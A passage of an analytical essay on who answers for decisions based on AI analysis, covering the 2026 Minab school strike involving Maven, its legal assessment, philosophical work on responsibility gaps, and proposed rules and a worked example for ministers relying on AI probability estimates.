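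Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added functions to Maven to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag errors that human reviewers had missed. This suggests such a check was feasible, but not that Palantir had promised one. Some of Maven's users apparently thought the software was checking the data, while Palantir thought that was the users' job. A similar misunderstanding about who was checking had let Curveball's claims through.

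CNN's report complicates this explanation. If commanders had already received alerts that the intelligence was old, they did not need Maven to flag it. Both reports could still be true if the alerts concerned the age of the entries and staff expected Maven to detect that this entry conflicted with newer images. The Pentagon's review may well show whether that was the case.

David Petraeus, a retired general who once led CENTCOM, said on 23 October that he believed a human had made the final decision. The military says commanders always do. This is probably correct, but an officer who approves a strike on a "naval base" also approves any mistake in the list, unless he has the time and information to question it. Manson argues that the speed of the process is now eroding the ability to cross-check. Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's founding director, told Semafor there was a risk of "short-circuiting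 critical human review".

Former officials made much the same point in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, Newsweek, 26 November 2026). They said AI-supported systems had largely done what they were programmed to do, and the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

### Who has answered for the strike

President Trump first blamed Iran for the strike. Lowell reports, citing two anonymous sources, that the CIA had initially told Trump the missile did not look American because its fins seemed too low for a Tomahawk. Within 24 hours the agency had seen video from other angles and realised its mistake, but Trump had already settled on that explanation and gave it to reporters. It is not clear when he heard the correction. A former CIA officer faulted the briefers too, saying that the best answer to a president's question is sometimes "you don't know". Trump could still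 have been more careful, since Hegseth was saying only that the matter was under investigation.

By June Trump was saying, "Mistakes are made. War is nasty." In July he told Fox News that old intelligence might have been a factor but that he did not think there could be "a conclusive report". He also suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site could be "AI generated".

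The military had drawn a firmer conclusion months earlier. Three sources told Cohen that within a week of the strike, the first two stages of its standard damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible. By early July nobody had ordered the third stage, in which DIA analysts normally review all the relevant intelligence. One source said leaders feared another row like the one over the DIA's report on the June 2025 strikes.

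A US official gave CNN a more innocent explanation. An independent investigation, led by a general from outside CENTCOM, was meant to replace the third stage. The general submitted his findings in April, and the official said CENTCOM then needed more time because the failures went back years. That is a fair reason for a slow final report, but it does not explain why CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews, which could have helped commanders still launching strikes avoid the same mistake.

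According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the report at least until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon had apparently still not released it by early December. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress had asked Hegseth in March about AI's role in the strikes, and about two dozen Democratic senators demanded the findings in July.

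No official has publicly accepted responsibility. CENTCOM has tightened its targeting procedures and begun using AI more widely to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Without the report, outsiders cannot judge whether these changes address what went wrong, or whether more AI will encourage the over-reliance that investigators reportedly found.

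### Was it a crime?

The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) concludes that the attack almost certainly broke this duty of precaution. The United States has not joined the treaty that sets out the rule, but it accepts that the rule binds everyone.

A breach is not automatically a war crime. In the spring, more than 100 legal experts said in a statement published by Just Security that the strike was probably unlawful and could be a war crime if those responsible had been reckless. CNN's report about the warnings therefore matters legally, because people who act on information they know is unreliable are much closer to recklessness than people who don't know.

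In September the UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. It said the school was "clearly identifiable" and the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department replied that it did not consider the report credible. Some independent lawyers also criticized the mission's reasoning. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) rejects the mission's analysis, while Rona thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing (*Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, 2026).

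In November, Just Security published a two-part study by two law professors, *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026). The study examines whether the available evidence shows a legal violation, and its second part deals with American accountability.

A charge under American military law might be easier to prove. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab revisited* (2026) quotes a legal analyst named Orenstein, who points to Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice. A prosecutor would have to show only that someone culpably neglected a legal duty, not that anyone meant to hit a school. Orenstein also argues that a human "must remain accountable at the point of approval". An Article 92 charge would suit an officer who dismissed a specific warning, but it would be harder to bring against whoever left two databases unconnected or cut the staff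 who might have noticed.

### How far the comparison with Iraq goes

Bush and Blair used intelligence to argue for a war, whereas the commanders at CENTCOM were choosing targets in a war Trump had already ordered. Nothing suggests that he reviewed this target. Human analysts also made the false entry, having listed the building years before Maven included a language model.

The entry was also much easier to check than an informant's story, because anyone at CENTCOM with an internet connection could have found the school. Minab is therefore weak evidence about AI analysis that its users cannot follow. It is stronger evidence of a simpler danger, that software can let an army act on a thousand old judgements in a day, before anyone rechecks them.

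## Answering for decisions based on AI analysis

When a decision involves AI, as at Minab, people have more opportunities to blame somebody else, or the software. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether AI can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. Their arguments bear on what a leader owes the public after acting on AI analysis that proves wrong.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible as long as it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. But some machines keep learning after they leave the factory. Matthias imagined an office lift that learns from the traffic in its building and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor, making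 him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this. Matthias concluded that in such cases nobody has enough control to be responsible, and called this the responsibility gap.

Matthias's lift acts by itself, whereas a minister decides what to do with an AI's analysis. But Matthias also pointed out that people cannot supervise a machine that has better information than they do, which is a problem even when the machine only gives advice. Henry Kissinger similarly worried about democracies relying on a supposedly superior system that cannot explain its decisions, according to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

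Some philosophers think the gap is harmless or does not exist. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that a bridge can collapse without anyone being to blame, and that society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but the dispute about AI is largely about what reasonable care means. According to Marc Champagne, Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap, while Peter Königs accepts that there is one but does not think it matters. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, think the problem lies in how people understand responsibility, not in the technology.

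Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that there are several responsibility gaps, including one in which nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm and another in which citizens cannot get an explanation for a public decision. The first can occur without the second, because a minister can explain why she relied on a model even if nobody could have foreseen its mistake. Governments can do more about the second gap, which depends partly on their contracts. In some American states, for example, private contractors could not or would not explain failures in the software used to allocate welfare benefits.

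### Does the leader always have to answer?

Maximilian Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that people can owe an explanation for harm even when they are not to blame. His example, borrowed from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a careful lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. Every driver has a duty to guard against this kind of harm, so the child's parents may ask the driver to account for it. Calling it bad luck and walking away would be callous. His answer can be short, and he deserves no blame if he took proper care.

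By the same reasoning, a minister who orders an attack because of a mistaken AI analysis has to answer for it even if she did everything right. She has to explain why she acted and what care she took, but not how the model works.

Kiener admits that most philosophers do not regard this as genuine responsibility. But a minister has to explain herself to the legislature because that is part of her job. British ministers accept the general principle. When an MP asked about AI tools helping to review consultation requirements, Thomas-Symonds (2026) replied in the parliamentary answer *Public Consultation* that "decisions remain the purview of ministers".

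### When is it reasonable to rely on AI?

Whether a leader is at fault is a separate question. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) compares AI to a cancer drug. A doctor cannot know exactly how either will perform for a particular patient, but others can still judge whether the doctor's decision to use it was reasonable.

The comparison with drugs is helpful, but researchers can test a drug on many patients, and they have far fewer hidden weapons programmes to test a model on. Matthias thought that even an excellent record did not settle who was responsible, because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly does not guarantee that one of them won't fail. That is true, but human advisers can't offer a guarantee either, and a good record on similar questions is one of the best reasons to trust an adviser.

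Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers the view that people should replace their own judgement with that of any AI that reliably outperforms them, since mixing in their own opinions would only make the result less accurate. He rejects it, partly because users may wrongly assume that the AI has already considered everything they know. He would still have them defer by default to a system with a well-established advantage, but not if:

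- the question is outside the area in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has information that the system probably did not consider.

The first exception alone would rule out automatic deference on most questions about secret weapons.

Wood and Rebera (2026) are more permissive in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*. They argue that people can responsibly use a system they don't fully understand if they have good judgement and know enough about what it does. They also treat judgement as a limited resource, which is a good reason to worry about officers who approve hundreds of targets a day. But an inquiry would find it hard to measure a minister's judgement, and could more easily establish what she asked and what she did with the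 answers.

### Sharing the blame

Kiener thinks AI creates too much responsibility rather than too little. Developers, testers, regulators and users may all have contributed to a harm, and one person's share does not shrink because others were involved. But questioning all of them is impractical, and picking out a few is arbitrary. This is the same problem of many hands, but it now includes suppliers.

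In practice, the blame may fall on whoever was closest to the machine. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver, since taking the blame protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no instrument that directly showed the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filters that set off the accident. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but argues that the public blamed them for much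 more than they controlled.

In a government department, the person in this position could be a junior official who checks AI drafts. Ian Murray (2026), in the parliamentary answer *Ministers*, told MPs that officials who use AI to draft advice for ministers must read it for accuracy and check that all sources are verified. This rule is sensible, but an official with 200 sources and one afternoon cannot follow it properly. If a serious mistake gets through, the managers who set the deadline should share the blame.

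RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* (2026) argues that commanders, analysts and technicians must all answer for Minab. That is right, provided that investigators also ask how much each of them could have affected the outcome.

A leader may gain little by blaming the software. In an experiment reported in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants punished people who had followed selfish advice just as much when it came from an AI as when it came from a human. They held the AI adviser slightly less responsible than the human one (an average score of 35.7 against 37.8). Voters judging a war may react differently.

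Kiener suggests that people can volunteer to answer for a harm, so that singling them out is no longer arbitrary. Governments could arrange this beforehand by naming the people who will answer. A mathematical result by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, described in *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), partly supports this idea. They showed that when a group judges options against several criteria, only a procedure in which one person determines the outcome avoids both gaps in responsibility and its fragmentation. Giving one person that much control would be unacceptable for most group decisions, but the final decision to use force often belongs to one person already.

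### Eight rules from Iraq

The Iraq findings suggest eight rules for governments that use AI analysis. Wood and Rebera would probably object that good judgement cannot be reduced to a rulebook, but these rules leave the decision to the leader. They are meant to give her better information and to let others see later how she judged it.

1. Keep analysis apart from advocacy. The dossier combined them, and the Iraq Inquiry recommended making different people responsible for each. An analyst using AI should ask a neutral question and finish the assessment before anyone drafts a speech from it. This is getting harder to enforce, because ministers and their political advisers now have approved AI tools of their own, as Murray (2026), in *Department for Culture, Media and Sport*, confirmed in June. One person can ask for the analysis and the arguments in the same conversation. The cost of separating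 them is that an honest assessment often makes for a less persuasive speech.

2. Name one official who owns the assessment and another who owns the decision. Several offices in Washington thought that checking Curveball was somebody else's job. The assessment's owner should be a senior analyst who can explain the evidence and refuse to sign. The decision's owner will usually be a minister. Australia has a related rule, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for AI accountability*, which requires designated accountability for each government use of AI that it covers. The danger is that the named analyst becomes a moral crumple zone, so she needs enough time and authority to do the job.

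3. Publish confidence and dissent with the conclusion. The American White Paper left out much of both. The summary of an AI assessment should give the probability, the model's record on similar questions and the strongest objection from a human analyst. Governments will object that this helps the adversary and their opponents at home. They can still protect the details of sources, but if they cannot reveal that serious doubts exist, they should not use the claim to persuade the public.

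4. Examine the opposite hypothesis. Officials never seriously considered that Iraq might have no weapons. An analyst can tell a model to assume that there are none and explain the same evidence, then judge which explanation fits better. She should not leave that judgement to the model, because models told to look for flaws can find them in sound conclusions. AI also makes doubts very cheap to produce, so officials who would rather ignore a real threat will always have some to cite.

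5. Fix in advance what would trigger a reassessment. The JIC never formally reviewed its judgement as inspectors kept finding nothing. The assessment's owner should decide beforehand how many empty searches, or the loss of which source, would require a new one. An adversary who learned of the trigger could exploit it, so it may have to stay secret. There is also a technical difficulty. If the supplier has updated the model since the first assessment, analysts have to run the old evidence through the new version too, or they won't know whether the evidence or the update changed the answer.

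6. Tell every recipient when an input or model proves faulty. Blair did not learn for about a year that SIS had withdrawn two important reports. An agency using AI needs a register of which papers relied on which reports and model versions. But developers keep finding faults in models, and ministers would soon ignore a weekly list of them. The agency could correct its files every time, and alert readers only when a fault might change a conclusion they had relied on.

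7. Let subject experts see the basis. Brian Jones's managers overruled him with a report he had not seen. Experts should see the original reports and the instructions to the model as well as its summary. Wider access increases the risk of a leak that could get an informant killed. Suppliers have secrets too, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that they often design their technology to keep users out. Governments can deal with that by making access a condition of the contract.

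8. Keep a record for a body that can question leaders as well as analysts. Butler's remit did not include the decision to go to war, and Chilcot's report came thirteen years after it. The record should include the leader's own reasons along with the model's inputs and outputs. The main objection is that people write less frankly when they expect an inquiry to read it. Some may move their real discussions to the corridor, and then the record will mislead.

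### What governments already require

After Iraq, both countries adopted standards for intelligence analysts that already cover confidence, sources and, for the JIC, dissent. An agency's finished assessment should meet these standards no matter how its staff drafted it, but the leader who reads it does not have to respond.

British rules on AI in the rest of government are mostly about using it safely and accurately. The AI Playbook is guidance, but departments have to follow the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, according to the parliamentary answer in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector*. The UK government's *Guidance to civil servants on use of generative AI* asks officials to tell readers in a footnote when they have used generative AI, which would help a minister work out what she is reading. But Murray (2026) acknowledged in *Government Departments* that in February 2026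 the government still had no compulsory system for counting every AI tool in use across departments. A department would need at least its own list before it could warn everyone affected by a faulty model.

In the United States, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office (M-25-21) required federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, monitor it and provide human oversight. The memorandum exempted national security systems, so it would not cover an AI assessment of a foreign weapons programme. RUSI reports that several Western armed forces require "appropriate" or "context-dependent" human involvement in military uses of AI, but such flexible wording does not guarantee that the human has time to check anything.

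Britain may soon have a stronger rule about what officials must disclose afterwards. The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, or Hillsborough Law, would require public officials to tell the truth about public tragedies. It is named for the 1989 stadium disaster that killed 97 Liverpool football fans, after which police covered up their own mistakes. Lawless (2026), in *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*, reports that MPs passed it unanimously on 14 July, after the government agreed to include the intelligence services through a "secure process" for sensitive information. The bill would also create an offence of misleading the public, according to Markson (2026), in *Duty of candour*. It was still not law at the end of October, and PoliticsHome's *The Hillsborough Law is not being scrutinsed enough* (2026) was calling for closer examination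 of it.

If it becomes law, it could make inquiries much more effective. But officials can disclose only what they remember or have kept, so it would work best alongside a requirement to record how a model contributed to a decision.

The government has been more cautious about the Ministerial Code, which sets standards for ministers' conduct. In its response to the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Ministerial Statements and the Ministerial Code* (2026), it agreed to broaden the code's language on accountability but refused to replace "should" with "must".

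### A minister and a 90% probability

Suppose a defence minister reads an AI system's estimate of a 90% chance that a hostile state has a hidden nerve-agent programme. An ally plans to bomb six suspected sites and wants her country to join. The figures in this example are invented.

She can begin by asking what "programme" means, since it could be a few chemists doing research or a factory filling shells, which pose very different dangers. She should also ask how soon the state could use a weapon, and against whom.

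Then she can ask whether anyone has tested this version of the model on similar questions. Suppose the agency finds 50 past questions where the model gave a probability of about 90%, and the event was real in 35 of them, or 70%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 81%, but 90% looks too high.

She can also ask how much depends on one informant. Analysts remove his reports, run the model again and get 60%. If they think there is one chance in three that he made everything up, the probability becomes:

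**(2/3 × 90%) + (1/3 × 60%) = 80%**

She should not simply combine this correction with the last one, because unreliable informants may partly explain the model's poor record.

Next, an analyst asks the model separately for the chance that there is no programme. If it gives 25%, the two answers add up to 115%, so at least one must be wrong. The minister should also find out which human analysts disagree and why. She may also have information that the model wasn't given. For example, a foreign colleague may have told her privately last month that one of the sites makes pesticides.

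After all this, the assessment's owner settles on 75%, with low confidence. Whether that justifies bombing depends on how much harm each choice would do. In the simplest case, where bombing would certainly work and waiting is impossible, it is worth doing only if:

**probability of a programme × harm the programme would do > harm the bombing would do**

If the minister thinks bombing would do 80% as much harm as the programme, she needs a probability above 80% to justify an attack. The model's original figure was above that threshold, but the revised one is not. Analysts are responsible for the probability, and she is responsible for weighing the harms.

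She may also be able to wait. Suppose inspectors can visit the six sites within a month, and each visit has an independent 30% chance of exposing a programme if there is one. If they found nothing in three visits, the probability of a programme would fall from 75% to about 51%, and if they found nothing in all six, it would fall to 26%. She could therefore ask for a new assessment if the first three visits expose nothing.

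Before she decides, her office should write down:

- the exact claim, the model version, the question it was asked and the reports it was given;
- the original 90%, the revised 75% and the reasons for the change;
- the strongest dissent, and her reply to it;
- her decision and her reasons, including how she weighed the harms;
- what would trigger a reassessment, and who must tell her when it happens.

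Suppose she joins the attack anyway, because she thinks the programme would do far more harm than the bombing, and searchers find nothing. An event with a 75% probability fails to happen one time in four, so the result alone does not prove that anyone was careless. An inquiry would have to look at what people did:

| What the inquiry finds | Is the minister at fault? | Who else might be? |
|---|---|---|
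| She asked these questions and described the doubts accurately in public | Not for the mistaken assessment, though she must still explain her decision and how she weighed the harms | Perhaps nobody |
| She told the legislature that intelligence had "confirmed" the programme | Yes, for adding certainty | The assessment's owner, if he saw the speech and did not object |
| The agency knew the informant had lied but did not tell her | Not for relying on him | Whoever held back the warning |
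| Three visits found nothing, and she attacked without a new assessment | Yes | The assessment's owner, if he did not remind her |
| The supplier knew the model exaggerated such risks and hid it | Only if she ignored other signs of the problem | The supplier, and officials who bought the model without testing it |

She would also have to answer for refusing to attack if the programme turned out to be real and people died. The same record would count for or against her, depending on whether she had weighed that risk carefully or ignored it.

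If she had asked no questions, joined the attack and happened to be right, she would have been just as careless as if she had been wrong. But there would probably be no inquiry, and she might trust the next 90% estimate even more.
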